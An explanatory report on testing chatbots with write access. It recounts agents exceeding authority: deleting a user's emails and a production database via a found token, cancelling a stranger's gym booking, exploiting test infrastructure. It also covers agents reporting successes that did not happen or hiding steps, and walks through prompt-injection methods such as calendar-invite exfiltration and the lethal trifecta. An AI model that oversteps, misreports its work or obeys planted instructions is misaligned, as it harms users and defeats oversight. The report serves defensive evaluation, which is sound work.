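OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks on desktop and web applications that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, its strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Snorkel AI reports an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. An agent that missed one checkpoint in every task would have a partial score of about 96% and a strict score of zero.

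Partial and strict scores are easy to confuse. In July 2026, Steel.dev listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the leader with 62.6%. This is a partial score, which Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* uses for ranking because it separates agents better. *OSWorld2.0* reports that the older GPT-5.5 levels off near 13%, apparently on the strict measure.

The strict score matters more for write access, because a half-finished change can be worse than none. If an agent cancels the Friday appointment and then fails to book the Thursday one, it passes some checkpoints but leaves the user with no appointment. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional workflows, gives both scores for the same models, and even the best models fully complete fewer than half of the tasks.

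The other tests in the table are more like using connectors than using browser agents. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, and MCP Atlas has tasks that need several MCP calls. The scores for both come from Agentpedia. HANDBOOK.md, described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, requires agents to follow a company's written policies while using internal tools and outside MCP servers.

| Test | Model | Date | Main score | Partial score |
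|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 62.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| HANDBOOK.md | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 52.3% | – |
| HANDBOOK.md | Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 47.1% | – |
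| HANDBOOK.md | Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 36.6% | – |
| Toolathlon | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 61.7% | – |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 59.9% | – |
| MCP Atlas | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 83.3% | – |
| MCP Atlas | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 82.2% | – |

Zapier, which sells software for connecting online services, has a business-workflow test called AutomationBench. Claude Opus 5 led it in August 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Vellum reports that the later Claude Fable 5.1 made its biggest relative gain on this test.

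Claude Fable 5 scored over 20 points higher on MCP Atlas than on Toolathlon in the same month, so a claim such as "agents now complete 80% of tasks" means little without the name of the test. HANDBOOK.md is probably the closest to how a chatbot would use a company's own connectors, because its agents have to follow the company's rules as well as find the right tool. A score of 52.3% on that test would be too low to let an agent make changes unsupervised. But test designers choose tasks that current models find hard, whereas most people want a chatbot for simpler jobs such as moving appointments. BrowseComp covers only searching, so it doesn't measure whether a chatbot can make changes in other services.

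The reasons for failure have also changed. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents no longer struggle much with basic controls, but they lose track of the user's conditions, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they could ask, and don't check their work. Some of these failures can occur in short tasks too. For example, the agent may miss an email from the dentist with a new time if it arrives while the agent is filling in the form.

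### Running a small trial

No published score covers a particular company's calendar, connector and typical requests, so it makes sense to run a trial. This takes a test account and perhaps a day's work:

1. Collect 20 different requests that people really make, in their own words. Include some awkward ones, such as a recurring meeting, two similar appointments, or a change that someone has already made.
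2. Write down the correct result for each request before running it, including what must stay the same.
3. Run each request three times, and restore the account to its starting state before every attempt.
4. Open the service after each attempt and compare it with the expected result. Ignore the chatbot's own report at this stage.
5. Record whether the chatbot made the right change, a wrong change or no change. For failures, note whether the cause was access, a refusal, an early stop or a model error.
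6. Read the chatbot's closing message last, and count how often it reported a success that hadn't happened.

Testers should count wrong changes and false reports separately. A chatbot that completes 17 of 20 requests and reports that it failed at the other three may be safer than one that completes 19 but makes a wrong change on the twentieth without reporting it.

A trial of this size can expose a bad connector, but it can't prove that a good one is dependable. If the chatbot completes 18 of 20 requests, the 95% confidence range for its true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. A perfect result still leaves more doubt than most people would expect:

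| Attempts, all successful | Lowest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

"Plausible" means that a chatbot with this success rate would have at least a 5% chance of a perfect result. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest plausible error rate, which is 1% after 300 attempts without an error. After 20 perfect results, the success rate could still plausibly be as low as about 86%, and at that rate the chatbot would complete eight independent requests in a row only about 30% of the time.

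When 20 requests are run three times each, the row for 20 is the cautious choice. Using the row for 60 would be a mistake because the three attempts at one request tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the account study. The repeats are still worth the time because they show which requests work only sometimes, and a demonstration is most likely to mislead about those requests. With more time, adding new requests is better than repeating the old ones more often.

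Small trials are also unreliable for comparing two chatbots. Even with 369 tasks, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on each agent's score, so the 1.6-point gap between their two best agents could easily be due to chance. With 20 requests and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is nearly 7 points. If one chatbot completes 19 requests and another completes 17, that is no reason to prefer the first unless their failures were very different.

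Testing alone is hardly practical for payments. To show with 95% confidence that payments go wrong no more than once in 2,000 times, the target in the earlier example, a company would need about 6,000 test payments without an error. Setting a spending limit takes far less work. For calendar edits, 60 different requests without an error would support a success rate of at least 95%, which may be good enough where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

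The result applies only to the version the company tested. Sonnet 4.6's score on ClawBench changed by more than 23 points with a different harness, and a new model or a rewritten tool description could also change the result. If the company keeps the 20 requests and their expected results, it can easily repeat the trial after each update.

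## Checking that it does only what the user authorised

A chatbot can produce the result the user wanted and still do something the user never allowed. For example, it might move a dentist appointment to Thursday at ten, as asked, but first delete a team meeting that was in the way. A trial would catch this if the tester had written down that the meeting must stay. The trial wouldn't catch a chatbot that read through the user's medical correspondence to find the practice's phone number, because reading doesn't change the account.

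Both are examples of overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user authorised, without an attacker's involvement. The connector's scopes don't determine what counts as overreach, because users usually authorise much less than the scopes allow. A connector that can edit events may be able to delete any meeting, but a user who asks it to move one appointment hasn't authorised it to delete anything.

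An agent can exceed its authorisation without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily has lost nothing she needed, but she had kept the decision for herself, and next time the agent might delete something important.

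### Four kinds of overreach

The kinds below have different causes, so they need different remedies.

| Kind | Calendar example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | The user says "clear Thursday afternoon", meaning "suggest what could move", and the chatbot deletes everything | A question to the user |
| Forgotten restriction | The user says "ask before deleting", but after a long session the instruction is no longer in the model's input | A rule in the harness |
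| Unauthorised shortcut | The chatbot should propose a new time to a colleague, but edits the colleague's calendar directly | Narrower access |
| Credential found along the way | The connector can't edit a shared calendar, so the agent uses an administrator's token it finds in a file | Narrow tokens, kept where the agent can't read them |

Clearer wording can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does little about a forgotten restriction, because the agent no longer has the wording. An agent that finds a credential can also get around the connector's permissions by using the credential instead of the connector. Three incidents from 2026 show how this happens.

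### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, drew attention in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) after an AI agent deleted her emails without permission. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main email account. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

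The likely cause is compaction. When a long session fills the model's input, the harness replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out her instruction. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation, because she had tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand and thought she might have missed one.

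SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence that the rule was still in the model's input during the deletions, because her question had just put it back into the input.

Accounts of the damage differ slightly. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent trashed or archived hundreds of them. Many mail services keep trashed messages for a while, so some may have been recoverable.

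Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented this, and the agent needed nothing more to make suggestions. If Yue had wanted the agent to carry out the deletions later, the harness could have held each delete request until she approved it. Compaction can't remove either limit, because neither depends on the model's input. The weeks of testing gave false reassurance because the test inbox was too small to trigger the problem, so a test account should be about as full as the real one.

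### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on and all the backups stored with it. The agent made one API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds.

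The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recounts how the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, which held PocketOS's production data and recent backups. The agent used a token it had found, which someone had created to manage web domains. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token also allowed the agent to delete volumes.

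The coding agent at PocketOS had production-level access, but the company doesn't seem to have granted it on purpose. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* gives a different impression, reporting that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". The difference matters to anyone reviewing a connector, because a list of what the company had granted wouldn't have included this token's real powers.

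A token restricted to domains would have stopped the deletion. Removing a "delete volume" tool from the agent might not have stopped it, because an agent that can read files and run commands can call the API itself. Storing the backups elsewhere would have limited the damage. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, though PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

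Crane also published the agent's "written confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself, which seems right. The log of API calls is better evidence, because a model asked to explain a deletion will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, an Australian known only as Andrew told ABC News about an OpenClaw agent that he had asked to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the first person's place, which moved Andrew to third. When he asked it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

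The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives a different order of events, in which the agent cancelled the stranger's place while testing what it could do, before Andrew asked about the list. If so, the agent can't have done it because it misunderstood his question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* presents the cancellation as a response to the question, in which case the agent took an unauthorised shortcut to a result he wanted.

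The gym's booking system didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. That check would have been the most effective limit. Andrew couldn't add it, but he could have used a connector that only changed his own bookings, or one that showed him each cancellation before sending it.

The story depends heavily on Andrew's account and the messages he shared. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published a notice the day after ABC's story, but the notice cites ABC and adds no evidence of its own. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially when other people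 or outside services are involved.

A disclosure OpenAI made the same month provides stronger evidence that agents exploit such flaws. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's testing infrastructure. They left credentials and techniques for later agents, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI platform.

### The deleted email that was still there

People usually learn of incidents like these because a user notices the damage. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead tested agents to look for failures. In February 2026, they gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, permanent storage and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their own isolated machines. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks, 20 researchers gave the agents requests and tried to make them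 fail.

One researcher, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As Natalie kept asking, it looked for other ways and suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone.

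Ash's owner, Chris, opened the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had only cut off its own access to the mailbox, and Chris had to reinstall the software.

Ash asked for confirmation twice, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account. An approval step is only useful if the harness sends the question to the right person. Ash also had no delete tool, but it could run commands and found a more destructive way to attempt the task. Removing a tool limits a chatbot much more when it can only use its connectors.

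Ash's message was one of several in which an agent reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. Agents in browser tests often do this too. A false report of a deletion may be especially harmful because the user may stop protecting information that is still there.

Agents also left programs running. In one test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the set-up was complete. A tester who looked only at the requested file would have missed the programs.

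Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, so their study gives no failure rate. Their set-up was also riskier than OpenClaw recommends, because strangers could message the agents directly. A chatbot with one user and a calendar connector can fail in far fewer ways.

### The study behind the 19.2% figure

Measuring how often agents exceed their authority requires also counting the runs in which they stay within it. In their October 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina did this in a simulated environment. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

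The researchers defined authority separately for each task, in what they call an authorization contract. It has three parts:

- the user's instruction, in ordinary language
- one or more criteria for completing the task
- one or more specific actions that the instruction doesn't authorise.

A run counts as out of authorisation if the agent takes at least one of the listed actions, whether or not it completes the task or harms anyone. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, so the run counts as out of authorisation even though the agent completed the task.

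The researchers based the tasks on 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, research papers and other public sources. They produced 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, making 286 in ten areas such as office work, travel and finance. They left the unauthorised action technically possible, and made sure the agent could also complete the task properly. A simulated user answered questions but didn't otherwise step in.

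They ran every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. The four models were GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of runs with an unauthorised action.

| Group of runs | Share |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness (lowest) | 10.5% |
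| GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness (highest) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Agent asked the user something before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't ask before finishing | 21.6% |

Agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs where they completed the task as in runs overall. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but had the highest rate of overreach. The harness also made some difference. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

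The researchers also compared 91 pairs of similar tasks in which the unauthorised action was directly harmful in one version and not in the other. Agents took the unauthorised action at rates of 17.9% and 20.8%, respectively. This gap could easily be due to chance, although SmarterArticles treats it as one of the most important results. It is safer to conclude that the prospect of harm didn't deter the agents much.

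The 19.2% rate includes more than overreach as defined here, because 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious instructions planted by an outsider. But removing those tasks probably wouldn't lower the rate. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a permitted route that took more steps.

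Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks "can expect" one of them to exceed what was authorised, because every task in the test contains some pressure to overstep, while many everyday requests contain none. But the test also misses any overreach outside its list of actions, and its runs lasted only about five minutes. An agent that works for hours has more chances to lose track of a restriction, as Yue's did. The figure is best read as a warning about awkward requests and a way to compare models and harnesses.

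Agents that asked a question took unauthorised actions less often, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that asking was the reason. The simulated user always knew the limits and never approved an unauthorised action, which most real users couldn't manage. Even so, agents took unauthorised actions in 14% of the runs in which they asked a question.

### Do more capable models overstep more?

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. They gave 13 models tasks with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email had all the contact details it needed, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but overstepped in 57.1%. It completed the task without overstepping in only 39.9%.

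Most of the overreach was reading more data than the task needed, often early in the run. The user would probably never notice this from the finished email. A connector that couldn't open the manager's mailbox would have prevented that part of the overreach.

These rates aren't comparable with the 19.2%, because the researchers selected tasks that tempted models to overstep. They accepted a task automatically only if models overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in these trials, later had the highest rate, at 60.5%, which may partly reflect the selection. Some tasks may also have been unfair. A human check of 20 tasks found a permitted way to complete only 70% of them, although at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without overstepping.

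Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship. This is probably because very weak models fail before they can overstep, and Zhang and colleagues tested no models that weak. In Cao and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9%. Among the six models in that study that completed at least 90% of their runs, the rate of overstepping ranged from 43% to 61%, and the largest Qwen model had the lowest rate. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the model also completes its tasks, and a better model may not stay within its limits any more reliably.

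### Counting only completions that follow the rules

Completion and overreach can be combined into one score. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call theirs Completion under Policy, or CuP:

CuP = tasks completed without breaking any policy ÷ all tasks

A task counts towards completion under policy (CuP) only if the chatbot completes it without breaking any policy. If a calendar chatbot completes 18 of 20 requests but breaks a policy in three of those 18, its completion rate is 90% and its CuP is 75%.

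The test has 375 tasks in three business applications, with 3,057 policies in total. A policy might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, or to stay out of financial reports. When policies conflict, the organisation's rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task instructions. If company policy requires new software projects to be private, the agent should keep a new project private even when the user asks for a public one.

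The researchers tested three browser agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first two columns of results count a success if any of three attempts succeeded, while the last column requires all three to succeed and follow the rules.

| Agent | Completed | CuP | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
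| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. The software repeated the policies with every new page, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the violations. Compliance also became harder with more policies. The agents completed 18.2% of tasks with one policy without breaking it, but only 7.1% of tasks with five or more policies without a violation.

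The percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of the policies also cover things other than authority, such as inventing data or failing to report an error. But the measure is easy to reuse. In a company's own trial, the tester can list two or three forbidden actions next to each request, such as "doesn't open other people's calendars", and then check both the log and the final state of the account. The tester needs the log because unauthorised reading doesn't change the account's final state.

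For chatbots with write access, it helps to report the number of rule-breaking runs alongside CuP, because CuP is zero both for a chatbot that refuses every request and for one that completes every request by deleting something it shouldn't.

### What collections of incidents can show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A version that followed METR's risk report for February and March 2026 listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach and for deception, meaning steps the agent took to hide what it had done. Twenty-five of the cases involved both.

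If agents sometimes hide an unauthorised step, a tester can't rely on their closing messages to find it. None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that it may be missing much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

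The catalogue can't show which company's models overstep most often. Anthropic's published safety documents supplied 21 of the cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but Anthropic may have described more of its incidents in enough detail to include. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the most interesting. The catalogue probably also leaves out cases where a model misunderstood the request, because METR looked for deliberate overreach.

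A collection of incidents, however large, also can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs went without one. Forty-four cases would be alarming in 100 runs but negligible in 100 million.

Surveys of companies are also hard to interpret without knowing how many times each firm ran an agent. Suppose 65% of firms report an incident caused by an agent. If each firm had made ten independent runs, the failure rate would be about 10% per run, but if each had made 1,000, it would be about 0.1%. The percentage of firms reporting an incident also depends on what the survey counts as one, and a company that sells protection against such incidents has a reason to define them broadly.

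A company can estimate how often its own chatbot takes unauthorised steps by logging every run and having someone review a random sample. As with a trial, finding no such steps in 300 independent runs would suggest that they occur in fewer than about 1% of runs. Reviewing only the runs that users complained about would have the same problem as the public collections.

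## Protecting against instructions hidden in content

Unlike overreach, prompt injection requires an attacker, who places text in content the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This content might be an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account, because the chatbot already has it.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

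When the calendar user asks what they have on Thursday, the harness gives the model the question, the tool descriptions and the appointments the calendar returned. The harness may label these parts, but the model receives them as one sequence of text. If an appointment's description contains an instruction, the model can treat it as one from the user. An ordinary calendar program doesn't have this weakness, because it only displays the description.

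In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text from a form as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, but language models have no reliable equivalent. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. A company that trusts its staff may not worry much about jailbreaking, but it is still exposed to prompt injection through emails that strangers send to its staff.

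*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks that arrive through content a chatbot retrieves. The paper found that instructions on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when visitors couldn't see them. Attackers could also email instructions to an assistant, hide them in an image, or use a short instruction to make the model fetch a longer one. They might not have to spell out every step, since a model could work some out from a goal.

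Before plugins launched in March 2023, OpenAI's testers also found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, according to the company.

### One invitation, three chatbots

Suppose a stranger sends the user a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction for the chatbot. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so it can be on the calendar even if the user never opens it. When the user asks what's on for Thursday, the chatbot reads the invitation along with the day's other events. The chatbot's tools determine what it can do next.

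A chatbot that can only answer questions can mislead the user. It might falsely report that the dentist has cancelled, or give the attacker's phone number as the dentist's. But it can't change the calendar, and the user can check the answer before acting on it.

A chatbot that can fetch web addresses can leak data, because any text added to an address reaches the site's owner. A hidden instruction could make the model add the user's appointments to an address on the attacker's site and then open that address. Nothing in the user's account would change, so checking the calendar afterwards would not reveal the leak.

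The chatbot may be able to send data out without a tool for fetching pages. Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can work in the same way.

A chatbot that can send mail can do much more damage. If it can also search the mailbox, it could forward private messages to the attacker. It could also write to the user's contacts, who would have little reason to doubt a message from the user's address. Greshake and colleagues warned that such an email could carry the instruction to the recipients' assistants, which might send it on.

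Researchers have demonstrated an attack that starts with a malicious Google Calendar event. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack combined an MCP calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The code tool was the most dangerous part because unrestricted code can send data almost anywhere.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data:

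- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

In the calendar example, the appointments are private data, the invitation is untrusted content, and fetching web addresses is how the data gets out. Removing any one of these would stop the theft. The untrusted content is often the hardest to remove, since a calendar that accepts no invitations from outside isn't much use for work.

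A single connector can supply all three. For example, a mail connector reads private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies. Willison describes a similar attack on GitHub's MCP server. The attacker could post an instruction in a public project's list of reported problems, where the agent would read it. The agent could then copy material from a private project into a proposed code change that the attacker could see.

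Willison also lists attacks of this kind on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. The companies fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the route that let the data out. But they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, which MCP makes easy.

The risk therefore depends on all the tools available in a session. An administrator might reasonably approve a read-only calendar connector and, separately, a read-only web tool, but a chatbot that can use both together can leak the calendar. It helps to list every tool available in a session and mark which of the three capabilities each one has. A custom MCP server counts as a way to send data out even if it only answers searches, since OpenAI advises organisations to treat any data they send to one as shared externally.

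The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker can also misuse write access without extracting any data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no private data has left the mailbox. A chatbot with write access is therefore at risk whenever it reads untrusted content.

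### Training the model and filtering its input

A company can train a model to ignore instructions in the content it retrieves. OpenAI does this by having its models practise resisting prompt injections produced by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, illustrates the improvement with a browsing task in an environment that included a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use.

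Training a model to resist hidden instructions requires almost nothing of the user and works in every session, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Models also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where they succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attackers may therefore need to change little when a company switches models.

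Filters are designed to catch malicious text before the model reads it, or suspicious tool calls before the harness runs them. For custom MCP apps, OpenAI screens prompts, blocks known malicious domains and checks calls that can write data. A filter can block legitimate content, because an honest email may well contain a request to forward a file or change an appointment.

Added safeguards can still greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker that could adapt its approach over 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The old safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8% to 2.0% with the improved safeguards, which is lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 without them.

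Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. A filter's catch rate against old attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will stop new ones.

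### Planning before reading

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted content but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

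Suppose the user asks the chatbot to move a dentist appointment to the time in the dentist's latest email. The first model plans to find the email, extract the time and update the calendar. The second model reads the email and returns a time. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the mail isn't forwarded, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one. The software can also enforce rules about data, such as never sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

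The design protects the choice of actions better than their details, since a false email can still supply the wrong time. Someone also has to write the rules. The approach works poorly for some requests, such as "do whatever the dentist's email asks", because the planning model can't list the steps without knowing what the email contains.

Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction in April 2025, but he points out that designs like this help application developers and not users who combine tools themselves. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend isolating untrusted input, because some of the attacks in their study worked on many models with only small changes. This separation seems well worth the effort for a company building its own chatbot for predictable tasks, such as rescheduling appointments or issuing standard refunds.

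### Tightening permissions during a session

The harness can also restrict the chatbot once it has read something untrusted. For example, the chatbot might be able to send email freely until it opens a message from outside the company, after which the harness blocks sending or requires the user's approval. This works even if the model follows the hidden instruction, because the harness enforces the restriction.

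The harness first has to identify which tools bring in outside text and which can send data out. MCP's existing hints provide only part of this information, and Model Context Protocol describes proposals for more specific labels. One would mark tools that expose the model to untrusted data, so the client could tighten approvals after such a tool is used.

The main drawback is that most useful sessions soon become untrusted. The calendar chatbot reads the stranger's invitation in its first call, before it has changed anything. If every later change needs approval, the user may see a prompt for each one. A narrower rule would interrupt the user less. After reading the invitation, the chatbot could still move the user's own appointments, but it couldn't add guests, send messages or open new web addresses.

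Starting a new session clears the untrusted text from the model's input, but the text can remain elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues warned that an attacker could get an instruction copied into a chatbot's long-term memory, where it would affect later conversations. A harness that resets its restrictions with each new chat should therefore also keep untrusted text out of memory.

### Lockdown Mode

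Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes many of the ways to send data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users. For those who leave network features on, it labels some of these features "Elevated Risk".

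In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's site never receives a URL containing the user's data. The stored copies may be out of date, which matters for information such as a dentist's holiday hours. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists other features that the mode disables, including deep research, agent mode and file downloads. ChatGPT also may not show images in its ordinary answers.

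Personal users also lose live access to connected services and write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections. In company workspaces, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing any access to untrusted apps, or any write action whose effects an attacker might see. For example, moving a dentist appointment on a private calendar changes only what the user sees, but adding a guest may send that person the event's title and notes. An administrator who treats all calendar edits as harmless could therefore leave attackers a way to extract private data.

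Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, so they can still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data could still leave through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features. The mode doesn't limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Lockdown Mode seems a good choice for someone who uses ChatGPT to analyse confidential files, but a poor one for someone who mainly wants it to manage bookings.

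### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They could see how the agent responded, rewrite their text and try again. Gray Swan doesn't sell the models it tested, but the test wasn't fully independent, because the models' developers sponsored it and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

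Attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, for Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), over about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often against tool calls, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% against agents that operated a screen.

For a chatbot with write access, the 0.5% figure understates the risk, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer. A payment to a stranger does harm even if the chatbot mentions it. Dziemian and colleagues report that robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts.

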